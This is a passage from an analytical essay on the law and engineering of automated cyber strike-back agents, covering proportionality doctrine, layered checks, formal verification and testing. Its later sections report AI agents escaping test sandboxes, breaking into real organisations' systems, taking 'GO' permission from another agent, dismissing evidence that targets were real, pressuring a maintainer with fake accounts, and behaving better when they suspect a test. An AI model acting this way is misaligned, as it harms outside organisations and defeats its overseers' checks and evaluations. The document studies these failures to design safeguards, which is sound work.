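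The exchange could begin without either State intending harm. An intruder might attack each country through hijacked machines in the other, and each defending system would then strike the country that seemed responsible. From then on the evidence would be genuine, because each State would be attacking the other. An analyst who started investigating at that point might easily confirm both accusations.

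Under international law, a lawful countermeasure is not a wrongful act, so its target has no right to respond in kind. At most one side can be entitled to strike at each exchange, which should prevent automated systems from trading strikes. To apply this rule, however, a system would have to recognise an incoming strike as a response and judge whether it was lawful, and it has no basis for doing either if the strike comes without explanation. A prompt message after each strike, identifying the State responsible and the attack it was answering, would at least let the other government know that the State claimed to be responding lawfully.

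A person needs to read any reply from the target, because an intruder could forge one and a language-model agent might believe the forgery. A system should therefore make at most one strike in answer to an attack, and any apparent reply should stop all further strikes until officials have spoken to the other government.

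## Keeping the strike proportionate

Even a single strike made after a proper demand can do too much damage. Each body of law that might govern the strike has a proportionality rule against excessive damage, but each rule compares the damage with something different. A strike can pass one test and fail another, so the people who set a system's limits need to know which comparison applies.

### Three tests with one name

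In the law of reprisals and countermeasures, proportionality means comparing the response with the earlier wrong. In the law of self-defence, it means comparing the force a State uses with the force it needs to stop an armed attack. In the law governing attacks in war, it means comparing the harm a commander expects to cause civilians with the military advantage the commander expects to gain. These tests are easy to confuse, partly because each area of law has its own article 51. Article 51 of the International Law Commission's articles limits countermeasures, article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence, and article 51 of Additional Protocol I protects civilians from excessive harm and from reprisals.

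Suppose a foreign State's operators knock a ministry's website offline for an hour, and the only way to stop them from doing it again is to shut down a regional data centre. As a countermeasure, the shutdown would be excessive, even though nothing smaller would work. If the operators were instead derailing trains and killing passengers, the victim could claim self-defence, and the same shutdown might be proportionate because nothing less would end the attack. In a war, planners would weigh what the data centre contributes to the enemy's forces against the harm its loss would do to civilians who depend on it, without considering the enemy's earlier conduct.

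| Test | What the response is weighed against | What the law judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reprisals and countermeasures | The earlier wrong and the injury it caused | The whole response to that wrong |
| Self-defence | What is needed to halt or repel the armed attack | The whole defensive operation |
| Law of attack | The military advantage expected | Each attack |

The self-defence test does not require a State to reply in kind. O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, notes that a State may answer a cyberattack with conventional force, and may have to if the attacker has few computers worth attacking. The total force must not exceed what the defence needs, and its overall effect on civilians and other States must not be excessive. In war this test applies in addition to the law governing each attack, so forty strikes could each comply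 with that law and still add up to an excessive defence.

### The Paris flights and the Danube

Article 51 of the Commission's articles requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question. This is stricter than the Naulilaa award, which condemned only reprisals out of all proportion to their cause. The Commission chose the positive wording because it feared that a ban on disproportionate measures would leave too much room for abuse. The rights in question include those of the State targeted by the countermeasure, and the position of other affected States may also count.

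The leading case on how to make the comparison was a dispute between the United States and France over air services. A 1946 agreement and a later exchange of notes allowed American airlines to fly from the US west coast to Paris via London. In 1978 Pan American announced that it would resume the service and move its passengers to a smaller plane in London. According to *Air Services Agreement Case* (2016), a summary from New York University's Institute for International Law and Justice, France objected that the agreement did not allow this. Pan American flew anyway, French gendarmes intervened at Paris, and the United States threatened to stop all of Air France's flights to Los Angeles.

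The arbitrators' award in the United Nations' *Case Concerning Air Service Agreement* upheld the American response. The two measures were plainly unequal, since France had objected to one way of running a route and the United States threatened to close a route. The arbitrators required "some degree of equivalence" between breach and response, but they considered the importance of the principle at stake as well as the two airlines' losses. The United States had built its air policy on agreements with many countries, and the French position could have affected them all. For that reason, the American measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate". The arbitrators admitted that neither side had given them enough evidence to be sure, and one of them, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts about the result.

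The International Court of Justice applied the same kind of reasoning in the Danube case of 1997, but ruled against the State that had responded. Hungary had refused to complete its share of a system of dams required by a treaty. Czechoslovakia answered by diverting the river into a canal on its own territory, taking 80 to 90 per cent of the water before returning it downstream. The Court agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty but found the diversion disproportionate, because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared resource and deprived Hungary of its fair share, with continuing effects on the ecology of the riverbank. The judges did not put a price on Hungary's breach or on the lost water.

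In both cases the result depended on the importance of a right that could not be valued in money. A strike-back system records quantities such as money lost and hours of service interrupted, which the judges found insufficient for judging proportionality. It has no comparable record of how much a principle matters to a government in its dealings with other countries.

### Measuring against the injury or against what will work

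Because a countermeasure is meant to make the other State comply, some lawyers argue that its size should depend on how much pressure that requires. A response that exactly matches the injury may be too weak to change a determined government's mind, in which case the injured State will have broken its own obligation for nothing. The Paris award gives this view some support. The arbitrators said that countermeasures should restore equality between the parties and encourage them to keep negotiating, a purpose that sets no numerical limit.

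The opposing argument is that a test based only on inducement allows ever larger penalties against a stubborn state. If a government refused to apologise for a minor intrusion, its victim could keep increasing the pressure until it had done thousands of times the original harm, and every increase would be "necessary". The Commission therefore tied the limit to the injury and treated it as partly independent of whether the measure was needed to secure compliance. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (2020), the American law professor Peter Margulies likewise treats the function of a countermeasure and its fit with the original wrong as separate conditions, so a measure may be unlawful even if nothing smaller would have worked.

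On the better reading, the injury sets a ceiling on the response, and the ceiling holds even if the attack continues. This rules out a common engineering design, in which a controller increases its output until it reaches a target, as a thermostat does with heat. A strike-back agent built this way would cut a session, then block the server, then block the neighbouring servers, until the attack stopped. It would be applying the inducement test without a ceiling.

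Margulies would let the injured State go somewhat beyond the limit. He reads the arbitrators' remark that proportionality is a matter of "approximation" as granting a margin of appreciation, the European Court of Human Rights' term for the leeway it allows governments. He argues that a State afraid of exceeding an exact limit would always aim below it, and its responses would be too weak to have any effect. But the arbitrators were describing how hard it was for them to judge proportionality on thin evidence, and the Commission later chose its wording to narrow a State's latitude. The margin is also riskier when responses are automated, because two systems that each added it to their replies would escalate.

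The arbitrators also warned that countermeasures can provoke a further reaction and called them "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". They thought moderation especially important in air traffic, because disturbing such a sensitive network can have wide and unforeseeable consequences. This warning applies at least as well to computer networks. The case also shows why a countermeasure's purpose matters in judging whether it is proportionate. The arbitrators could not tell whether the United States wanted simple reciprocity, a faster settlement or an example to deter other countries, and doubted that its officials had studied the question closely. Officials who set the limits for a strike-back system have time to consider its purpose and write it down.

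### Limits that no calculation can override

Some acts are unlawful as countermeasures however serious the original wrong. Article 50 of the Commission's articles excludes the threat or use of force and breaches of fundamental human rights, of humanitarian rules that forbid reprisals, and of peremptory norms, the few rules from which no State may ever depart. A State must also follow any procedure it has agreed for settling the dispute, and respect the inviolability of diplomats and of their premises, archives and documents. It therefore may not strike back at a server in an embassy, even if the intrusion came from that server.

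The ban on force is hard to apply because States have not agreed on where force begins in cyberspace. Physical damage is the clearest sign of force. Margulies places a flood of traffic below that threshold because the network works normally again once the flood stops, although he adds that a flood lasting months would no longer be temporary. An agent may disable a server without detecting that it also controls a pump or a ventilation system, and an action that the designers classed as a brief interruption could then injure someone.

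On human rights, the Commission drew on a UN committee's comments about economic sanctions, which distinguish pressure on a country's rulers from suffering among its most vulnerable people. It also cited the rule that a people may never be deprived of its own means of subsistence. If a server handles prescriptions for a rural clinic or orders for a food-aid programme, the injured State can't justify harm to patients or hungry families by weighing it against its own injury.

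In war, the treaties that protect prisoners, the wounded and civilians from reprisals also protect particular objects. The 1949 conventions cover medical buildings, and a 1954 treaty covers cultural property. Additional Protocol I, which has 174 parties, covers the natural environment, dams, dykes, nuclear power stations, and things that people need to survive, such as crops and water supplies. *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* observes that this leaves only military objectives open to reprisal, and an army may attack those anyway. A lawful reprisal against them would have to use a forbidden method or weapon.

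Five parties to the Protocol qualified their acceptance of these bans, but only the United Kingdom did so unequivocally. Its reservation still does not permit anything that the 1949 conventions forbid. France, Germany, Italy and Egypt used ambiguous wording to reserve a right to respond to violations.

| State | Position on joining the Protocol | Later position on reprisals against civilians |
|---|---|---|
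| United Kingdom | Reserved a right to take them, on conditions | Denies that custom forbids them |
| France | Would use means it considers "indispensable", in conformity with international law | Its 2022 manual forbids them, but it has disputed that the related ban on environmental reprisals is custom |
| Germany | Would respond by all means international law admits | Its manuals forbid them |
| Italy | Almost the same words as Germany | Its manuals are ambiguous |
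| Egypt | Would respond by all means international law admits | Treats the ban as customary law |

The United States has not joined the Protocol and rejects the view that customary law forbids such reprisals. The article concludes that a customary ban probably exists, but that the United States and the United Kingdom have objected so consistently that it may not bind them. If several allies share a system, the safest target list is the strictest ally's. Writing that list into software is much easier than having the software determine whether an address in another country belongs to an army, a bank or a dialysis centre.

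### Harm to people in the path of the strike

A countermeasure may hurt people who have done nothing wrong. If a State suspends a trade agreement, companies on both sides may go bankrupt, and the Commission accepted that a State cannot avoid such indirect effects entirely. A third State can complain only if the measure breaches an obligation owed to it. So if a French firm loses its website because its server was in the responsible State, the loss is indirect. But if the striking State's malware spreads to computers in France, France can complain that the operation violated its own rights.

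The choice of tool is as important as the choice of target. A command sent to one server is easier to contain than a worm, which may copy itself to machines that no official chose. O'Meara thinks a self-replicating tool would on its face fail the test of necessity in self-defence, because the State cannot direct it at the attacker alone. He also notes that operators may be unable to predict the route their operation takes through the network, and that military systems often share cables, satellites and routers with civilian ones. He argues that a State that can't estimate the possible harm to civilians may be unable to comply with proportionality, and the law then prohibits the tool.

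If an agent cannot estimate who depends on a machine, its designers should have it treat a strike on that machine as excessive. If it counts the unknown harm as zero, it will favor the targets with the least complete records, because they will appear to have the fewest users.

An outage affects bystanders whichever country they live in, and some military lawyers have suggested protecting them regardless of nationality. Under the US Defense Department's manual, a cyber operation below the threshold of force should not cause unnecessary inconvenience to civilians or neutral persons. Critics regard this as American policy, not binding law. Schmitt has proposed, also as policy, that States refrain from operations whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected benefit. A reviewer can adopt either standard before the legal argument is settled.

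### The hospital's customer-hours

In the hospital case, the rented server is in a third country, so the law of countermeasures cannot justify even a moderate strike on it. To look at proportion alone, suppose instead that the server is in the State responsible for the intrusion. One simple measure of harm to bystanders is the customer-hour, or one customer without service for one hour.

| Option | Customers touched | Time without service | Customer-hours |
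|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the intruder's session | 1 | Until the next login | Almost none |
| Block the server briefly | 300 | 10 minutes | 50 |
| Suspend the server | 300 | 6 hours | 1,800 |
| Erase the server | 300 | Permanent for anyone without a backup | No meaningful figure |

Data erasure can't be scored in hours alongside temporary harms, because the lost data does not come back. Assigning it a large number, such as 100,000, only hides the problem, because an agent facing a serious enough attack will then calculate that erasure is justified.

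Suppose the designers limit each strike to 2,000 customer-hours of lost service. Suspending a server with 300 customers for six hours falls within the limit. The intruder then moves to another rented server with 300 customers, and the agent suspends it too. After forty servers, bystanders have lost 72,000 customer-hours, 36 times the limit, although every strike complied with it. The same total would result if one rule protected forty hospital groups and fired once for each.

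Proportionality applies to everything done in response to one wrong, taken together. The Commission wrote that a State that commits a wrong does not expose itself to any "combination of countermeasures, irrespective of their severity or consequences". If the limit for the whole response were 5,000 customer-hours, the agent could suspend two servers, which would use 3,600, but not a third, which would bring the total to 5,400. If ten agencies each ran an agent with its own allowance of 5,000, the real limit would be 50,000, so all the systems responding to the same wrong need to share one total.

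Keeping a single running total for all strikes would also be a mistake. If one State is behind the intrusions at all forty hospital groups, its wrong is forty times as extensive, and 72,000 customer-hours may be commensurate with it. If the intrusions are unrelated, the injury to one hospital cannot justify harm done in response to an injury to another. The system therefore has to attribute the intrusions before it can tell which strikes to count together.

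The harm to the hospital is also uncertain when the decision is made. Suppose the intruder needs four hours to encrypt 200,000 files. After 90 seconds, it has encrypted about 1,250, or 0.6 per cent. The injury "suffered" is still small, and the case for a six-hour suspension depends on a forecast. A State could reasonably argue that harm already under way should count, but the forecast comes from the agent, and an overestimate will make a larger strike seem proportionate. On self-defence, O'Meara similarly advises defenders to limit their first operations until they understand the full threat.

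### What a machine can count and what someone must judge

An agent can reliably compare its own options when one achieves as much as another with less harm to bystanders. Margulies argues more generally that if a State can get the same benefit while halving the inconvenience to civilians, the avoidable half is excessive. In the hospital case, if cutting the session would stop the encryption, all 1,800 customer-hours of the suspension are unnecessary. The agent can work this out without knowing how serious the intrusion was. It only needs to predict correctly whether the smaller measure will work, and it can often try that measure first.

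Customer-hours do not measure the value of the service, so a hobbyist's website counts as much as a payment company's server. If one of the 300 customers runs a booking system that 10,000 patients use, those patients alone lose 60,000 user-hours in six hours, far more than the total in the table. The harm also depends on the time of day and on whether a customer has a second server elsewhere. An agent could estimate some of this from public records, but the customers and the hosting company know best, and the agent has not asked them.

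The gravity of an attack and the importance of a right can't be counted in this way. Encrypting patient records is graver than defacing a brochure, even if both take the same number of files offline, and a deliberate attack on a hospital is graver than an infection that spread there by accident. Margulies ranks election integrity among a State's most important interests, so he finds that the United States clearly acted proportionately when it reportedly knocked a Russian agency offline in 2018 in response to election interference. His conclusion is plausible, but it depends on weighing one country's elections against another's control of its own networks, and the two governments would weigh them differently.

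A government could decide part of this in advance, for example by ranking hospitals above tax offices and setting a ceiling on the response for each. The Paris case shows why a ranking would not be enough. A disagreement about the size of a plane was important because of American agreements with countries that were not parties to the dispute. Similarly, a minor intrusion may matter greatly because it breaks a promise made at a summit the week before, or because other States are watching how the victim responds. Officials would have to supply that information, and they would argue about what it means.

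A language model that can write a reasoned assessment of proportionality may still escalate when it also chooses the response. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put models in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and one of the three starting scenarios was a cyberattack. All five models escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

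Those models date from 2023, but newer ones have also escalated. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance.

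Neither experiment asked a model to apply the law of countermeasures, and a model that plays a nuclear power in a war game may behave differently from one that guards a hospital under narrow instructions. Payne's finding about threats still poses a problem for automated countermeasures, which are lawful only as a means of inducing compliance. Pressure may be less likely to induce compliance if a model also makes the other side's decisions. The results are also a reason to test a strike-back agent over many rounds against an opponent that responds, because a model that answers one question about proportionality sensibly may still escalate over fourteen turns.

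### Precautions before and after a strike

Margulies supports autonomous responses because he thinks a State that must wait for human approval may lose the ability to respond at all. He also accepts that the systems have serious faults. Their answers can change arbitrarily when a small detail of the input is altered, they absorb the biases of their training data, and they are hard to explain. He cites a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well in the data only because doctors, knowing the danger, had sent them straight to intensive care. A strike-back system could make the same kind of error if past strikes looked harmless only because careful officials had chosen the targets.

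His answer is to extend the duty to take feasible precautions, which the law of attack already imposes, to self-defence and countermeasures. He concedes that, as an independent duty, this is a proposal for what the law should become. His stronger claim is that a State can use the precautions it took as evidence that it acted with care, and he would allow the margin of appreciation only to States that took them. This condition makes his margin easier to accept, but an innocent third State would still bear damage that the striking State could excuse by showing that it took precautions.

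Margulies groups the precautions under reconnaissance, coordination, repairs and review. Reconnaissance means mapping an adversary's networks before any attack, so that an automatic response is based on knowledge of them. He even says that a State must spy where feasible. In his example, a State plants software in a rival's government networks, where it monitors for an attack and can launch a matching response from inside.

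This is the least convincing of his proposals. States such as France treat unauthorised entry into their systems as a breach, so a precaution meant to keep a later response lawful could itself be the first wrongful act. It could also start the conflict it was meant to limit. O'Meara describes how hard it is for a State to tell whether software planted in its systems is preparation for a distant contingency or a sign that an attack is imminent. A rival that finds software able to attack from within might reasonably fear an imminent attack. Defenders can get part of the benefit without entering anyone's network by asking hosting companies in advance how their servers are shared and which support essential services.

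Coordination means checking one automated method against another. Margulies points to the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which software acted on a single faulty sensor and pushed the planes' noses down. A second, independent model that estimates the number of bystanders from different data could catch an error in the first, while a second copy of the first model using the same customer list would add little.

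If a countermeasure damages systems in a third State, Margulies would require the striking State to supply a patch where it can. He would count the harm the patch prevents in the striking State's favour, but would still count in full any harm that occurred before the patch took effect. He suggests a neutral clearing house, modelled on the Red Cross, for rivals that distrust each other's software. A hosting company would have good reason to distrust a patch from a government that had just broken into its server, so a full description of what the strike changed may be more useful than the patch.

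Margulies wants independent people to review completed strikes. To assess proportionality, they would compare the harm that the agent predicted with the harm that occurred. If the agent forecast 1,800 customer-hours and the hosting company reports 60,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of 33, and every limit that relied on such forecasts needs correcting before the agent strikes again. Reviewers need the company's figure because the agent's own records would omit any customers it failed to count.

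## Building the limits into the system and testing them

By the time reviewers correct a bad forecast, the strike that relied on it has done its damage, so officials have to build their limits into the system before they switch it on. The Australian Army Research Centre describes autonomy as control that people exercise in advance instead of during an operation. Engineers can exercise that control through a fixed check outside the AI model, through an instruction to the model, or by relying on the model's own judgement.

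### Checks, instructions and judgement

A fixed check is a program that compares each action the agent proposes with a set of rules, then allows or blocks it. The check should hold the passwords and the network connection that a strike needs, so that the agent can only submit requests. Its rules can list the permitted targets by address and account, and make each approval expire at a set time. They can also cap the number of strikes per hour and the total harm done in response to one wrongful act, and end a strike automatically when the responsible official stops confirming it. If the check cannot read its clock or its list of targets, it should block the strike.

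Such a check can guarantee that no request outside its rules leaves the network, however the model behaves, provided that every route out of the agent's machine passes through the check and the permitted actions are narrow. "End session X on account Y" is narrow enough, but "Run a command on server Z" is too broad because the agent could put anything into the command and the check would compare only the server's address. Even a well-built check cannot detect whether an address on its list still belongs to the intruder.

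An instruction is text that the model reads along with its task, such as "do nothing that affects the other customers". It can express limits that no list could capture. It makes the model more likely to comply but cannot guarantee that it will, and anything else the model reads, including text that an intruder has left on the server, can weaken its effect.

The model's judgement has to cover situations that the written limits don't address. For example, an agent may find that a server named in its order now handles ambulance calls, which neither the list nor the instruction mentions. Nobody can guarantee that it will notice this and hold back. Designers should therefore let the model's judgement cancel or narrow a strike but never extend one. A misjudgement could then block a lawful strike or let through a harmful one that the order allowed, but it could not take the agent beyond the order.

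### One order for the hospital

Suppose the country that hosts the rented server has consented in advance to narrow strikes on servers like this one. An official signs an order that names one server and one account. The order allows the agent to end the intruder's session and block the account for up to an hour, without affecting the other 300 customers. Each part of the order depends on all three layers.

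| Part of the order | Fixed check | Instruction to the model | Question for the model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server, one account | Refuses every other address and account | Do not look for the intruder elsewhere | Is the intruder still using this account? |
| End the session; block for up to an hour | Accepts only these two requests and times the block | If the check refuses a request, report it and stop | Is ending the session enough? |
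| No effect on other customers | Lifts the block if the rental company reports an outage | Do nothing that other customers would notice | Does any of them rely on a program in this account? |
| Lapses after two hours, or when the attack stops | Deletes the permission at the set time | Report when the encryption stops | Has the intruder given up or only paused? |

The agent asks to end the session, and the check passes the request because it matches the order. While preparing to block the account, the agent finds a clinic's appointment system running in it. The intruder had stolen the clinic's password, but the official did not know this, so the order permits the block and the check would allow it. The instruction protects only the other customers, and the account named in the order is the clinic's. Only the model's judgement can prevent the block, so the agent should leave the account open,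 tell the official what it found, and wait.

Meanwhile the intruder logs in again through a neighbouring account. The agent asks to end that session too, but the check blocks the request because the official never approved action against that account. The agent may then look for a way around the check, as several AI agents did in 2026 when they met an obstacle.

### Agents that left their exercises

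AI companies test how well their models can hack by having them search practice networks for a hidden piece of data called a flag. During such exercises in 2026, models from four companies entered real systems that belonged to outsiders.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case. In July, the company was testing agents that it had tried to isolate from the internet and expected to work separately. The agents found unintended ways to reach the internet and leave one another messages. They divided up the work and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their exercises.

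One agent paused because it had concluded that harming real infrastructure was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and carried on. A strike-back agent that accepted permission from another agent would break the rule that only the competent authority can order a reprisal. Other agents read the same messages and declined to take part.

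The exercises gave the agents no accepted way to give up. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the correct flag but kept attacking because they believed the scoring program required further proof. A strike-back agent told to "stop the attack" could likewise have a goal that it cannot reach, or that it has already reached without recognising it.

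OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but its testing partner, Irregular, left a connection open by mistake. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among test runs its first search had missed.

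Irregular also ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models entered real systems. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Meta said its model had exploited a weakness in an outside service after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access (The Star, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*).

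In one of Anthropic's cases and in Google's, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 recognised the company was real, but assumed it was a permitted target because it had the right name and was reachable. An order that identifies its target only by name could lead to the same error.

These results come from models running without the protections that customers get. Anthropic found that the classifiers that block hacking on its public model Fable 5 would have stopped its three main incidents. OpenAI found that its agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. A strike-back operator could keep the standing instructions but would have to switch off any classifier that blocks hacking, because the agent's purpose is to break into other people's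 machines.

### Evidence that the model explained away

Anthropic at first described its incidents, in which models treated real systems as part of a simulation, as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It withdrew that judgement in September after a closer study found that the models had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated. This finding is directly relevant to the legal duty to inquire before a reprisal.

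The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which released harmful software to the public. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the run, one piece at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly identified such signs at only 1% of its steps during the run. Almost all of the evidence did come from real systems, so a reader that called everything real would have scored even higher, which weakens the comparison. It still shows that the model could recognise signs that it dismissed while it had a task to finish.

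Recognising the signs also did little to change the model's behaviour. Anthropic reran the moment at which the model committed to the attack, with stronger evidence that the target was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, as often as before. When the model admitted that it might be causing real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or narrowed its actions in 7%.

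The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar incident in July, during a test in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). No harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They found similar but less marked results in other companies' models.

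An inquiry into whether a violation occurred must be able to find that none did. That finding would stop an agent tasked with striking from completing its task, and on this evidence the agent may interpret the facts to avoid it. The inquiry must also control whether the strike goes ahead, which a finding in the model's own reasoning evidently does not. Designers should give the inquiry to a different system that has no strike to carry out, and have the fixed check refuse every request until that system's finding and an official's approval are on record. Separation will not catch a false flag, because a system with no strike to carry out can still accept forged evidence.

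Some simpler measures worked in Anthropic's reruns. When researchers added a line stating that the target was a live system on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated substitute. When they reminded it which systems were in scope, it stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since then. An operator should therefore repeat the limits at every step and still expect roughly one failure in ten.

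Permission to give up also helped. Anthropic's internal research model had gone looking for other machines after its assigned target shut down. In reruns, researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if the exercise was broken, and it always did so within four steps of finding the target gone. If a strike-back system finds that no lawful strike is possible, that should likewise count as a successful result.

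### Failure rates, and models that suspect a test

Newer models break out of their limits less often. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, against roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The latest figures come from a different test, in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. A sandbox is a sealed environment in which a model's actions should have no outside effect. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

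Even after a twelvefold improvement, the rate is too high for any operator to accept without a fixed check. If every scenario carried a 3.1% risk, an operator who ran 22 of them would face an even chance of at least one breach. The weakened sandbox gave the model more opportunities to exceed its limits than a sound one would, so the test does not measure how often the model does so in ordinary work.

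These rates are also less reliable than they look because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This suspicion matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, so the useful evidence is about that effect.

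Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its audits and found that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A small experiment on Fable 5.2, which is on general release, suggests a large effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the model cheated in 34% of runs of an exercise that tempted it to cheat, but in only 7% when one added line said that the exercise measured agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, used a very obvious trap and may not generalise, but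 a reviewer who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the cheating rate nearly fivefold.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model aware of being tested could appear harmless and then behave differently in use. It argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings to detect this. A strike-back agent might also mistake a real operation for an exercise, as the models in the 2026 incidents did when they treated real systems as a simulation. It might then be careless in the operation even if it was careful in the test, where it suspected that someone was watching. A fixed check avoids both problems because it applies the same rules in tests and real operations.

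### What a proof can cover

Engineers can go beyond testing a fixed check and formally verify it, producing a computer-checked mathematical proof that the program meets a written specification for every possible input. DARPA's HACCS programme asked for such proofs of its agents' rules of operation. For a strike-back check, the specification might require that no request leaves unless its target is on the list, its approval is still valid and the total harm stays under the cap.

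A proof can reveal errors that testers would probably miss. Suppose the cap for one wrong is 5,000 customer-hours, each suspension uses 1,800, and the check has already allowed one. Two agents then submit requests at the same instant. The check adds 1,800 to the existing 1,800 for the first agent, finds the sum under the cap, and approves. Before recording that strike, it reads the total for the second agent as still 1,800 and approves again, which brings the real total to 5,400. A tester might run the system for months without two requests colliding, but a proof has to cover every possible order of events, so it would fail until the engineers fixed the flaw. The usual remedy is to test the cap and reserve the harm in one indivisible step.

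The proof covers only what the specification describes. It cannot show that an official listed the right server, that the account still belongs to the intruder, or that a permitted command will do only what the engineers expect on a stranger's machine. It also rests on assumptions. For example, when Australian researchers completed a proof in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system, they assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. A proof about the check also does not establish that nothing can bypass it. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in a software-supply service available inside it.

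No comparable proof exists for a large language model. In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved properties of small neural networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions, each with 300 processing units. Language models are vastly larger. A proof also needs the property written as a formula, and nobody has one for "this account belongs to the intruder" or "this harm is proportionate". Engineers can prove that a model's requests will go through the check, which makes the model's own reliability less important, but they have only test results for what the model does within the order.

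### Bearman's safeguards

In Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes eight conditions that officials should adopt before they allow AI agents in the American programme for private cyber operations. The government would test each system in a secure, realistic copy of a computer network. Senior officials would then certify that the system is fit for the programme, and political leaders would certify that using it is appropriate. The relevant committees of Congress would learn of each decision, including refusals, and the reasons for it.

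Bearman wants real-time monitoring during operations and built-in ways for operators to intervene, constrain the system or shut it down. He also asks for detailed, tamper-proof logs. Officials would limit AI operations to targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk. Companies using AI would face stronger penalties for breaking their contracts or acting negligently, and stricter reporting rules when an operation exceeded its limits.

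The double certification fits the law well because it separates the engineering question from the political one and has a named person answer each. The monitoring and shutdown conditions would supply the supervision that critics found missing from the memorandum. The testing condition has weakened since Bearman proposed it in August, because the newest models often treat a situation as a possible test. His list also sets no expiry date for certificates. Like a strike order, a certificate should lapse when the supplier replaces the model, and also when anyone changes its instructions or tools. His reporting rules would require notice to Congress, but not to the foreign owner of a server that an agent damaged by mistake.

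### A reviewer's procedure

A reviewer should first test the fixed check without the model. Testers submit expired approvals, addresses one digit away from a permitted one, and pairs of simultaneous requests. They also disconnect the check from its clock to see whether it refuses requests. A separate team then starts from the agent's machine and looks for any route to the outside that bypasses the check. In Irregular's exercises, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until a review in July, although the first of Anthropic's incidents happened in January.

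The agent's own tests should include exercises with no lawful solution. Anthropic admits that it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. For strike-back, testers can let an approval expire halfway through, move the intruder to a neighbouring account, plant a false permission on the server, or place a clinic in the target account. They should repeat each exercise with and without a line saying it is a test, because a large gap between the two sets of results would make them a poor guide to live use. They also need many repetitions, because even if UK AISI had seen no breach in its 43 runs, the true rate could still have been as high as 7%.

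Before any real strike, the agency can run the agent on live alerts with the check set to refuse everything, and study what the agent would have done. Because the alerts are real, the agent is less likely to recognize a test and behave differently, though this cannot show how it behaves inside a foreign server. In the final test, the official named in the order tries to stop a mock strike at night, and the agency times how long it takes.

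The reviewer should demand a log of every request, including those the check refused, with the order it relied on, the evidence the agent had at the time, and the version of the model and its instructions. Refused requests are especially useful because they show what the agent would have done without the check. The log should sit on a machine that the agent cannot reach. Each entry can include a short code computed from the entry before it. If another office keeps a copy of the latest code, it can detect changes to earlier entries.

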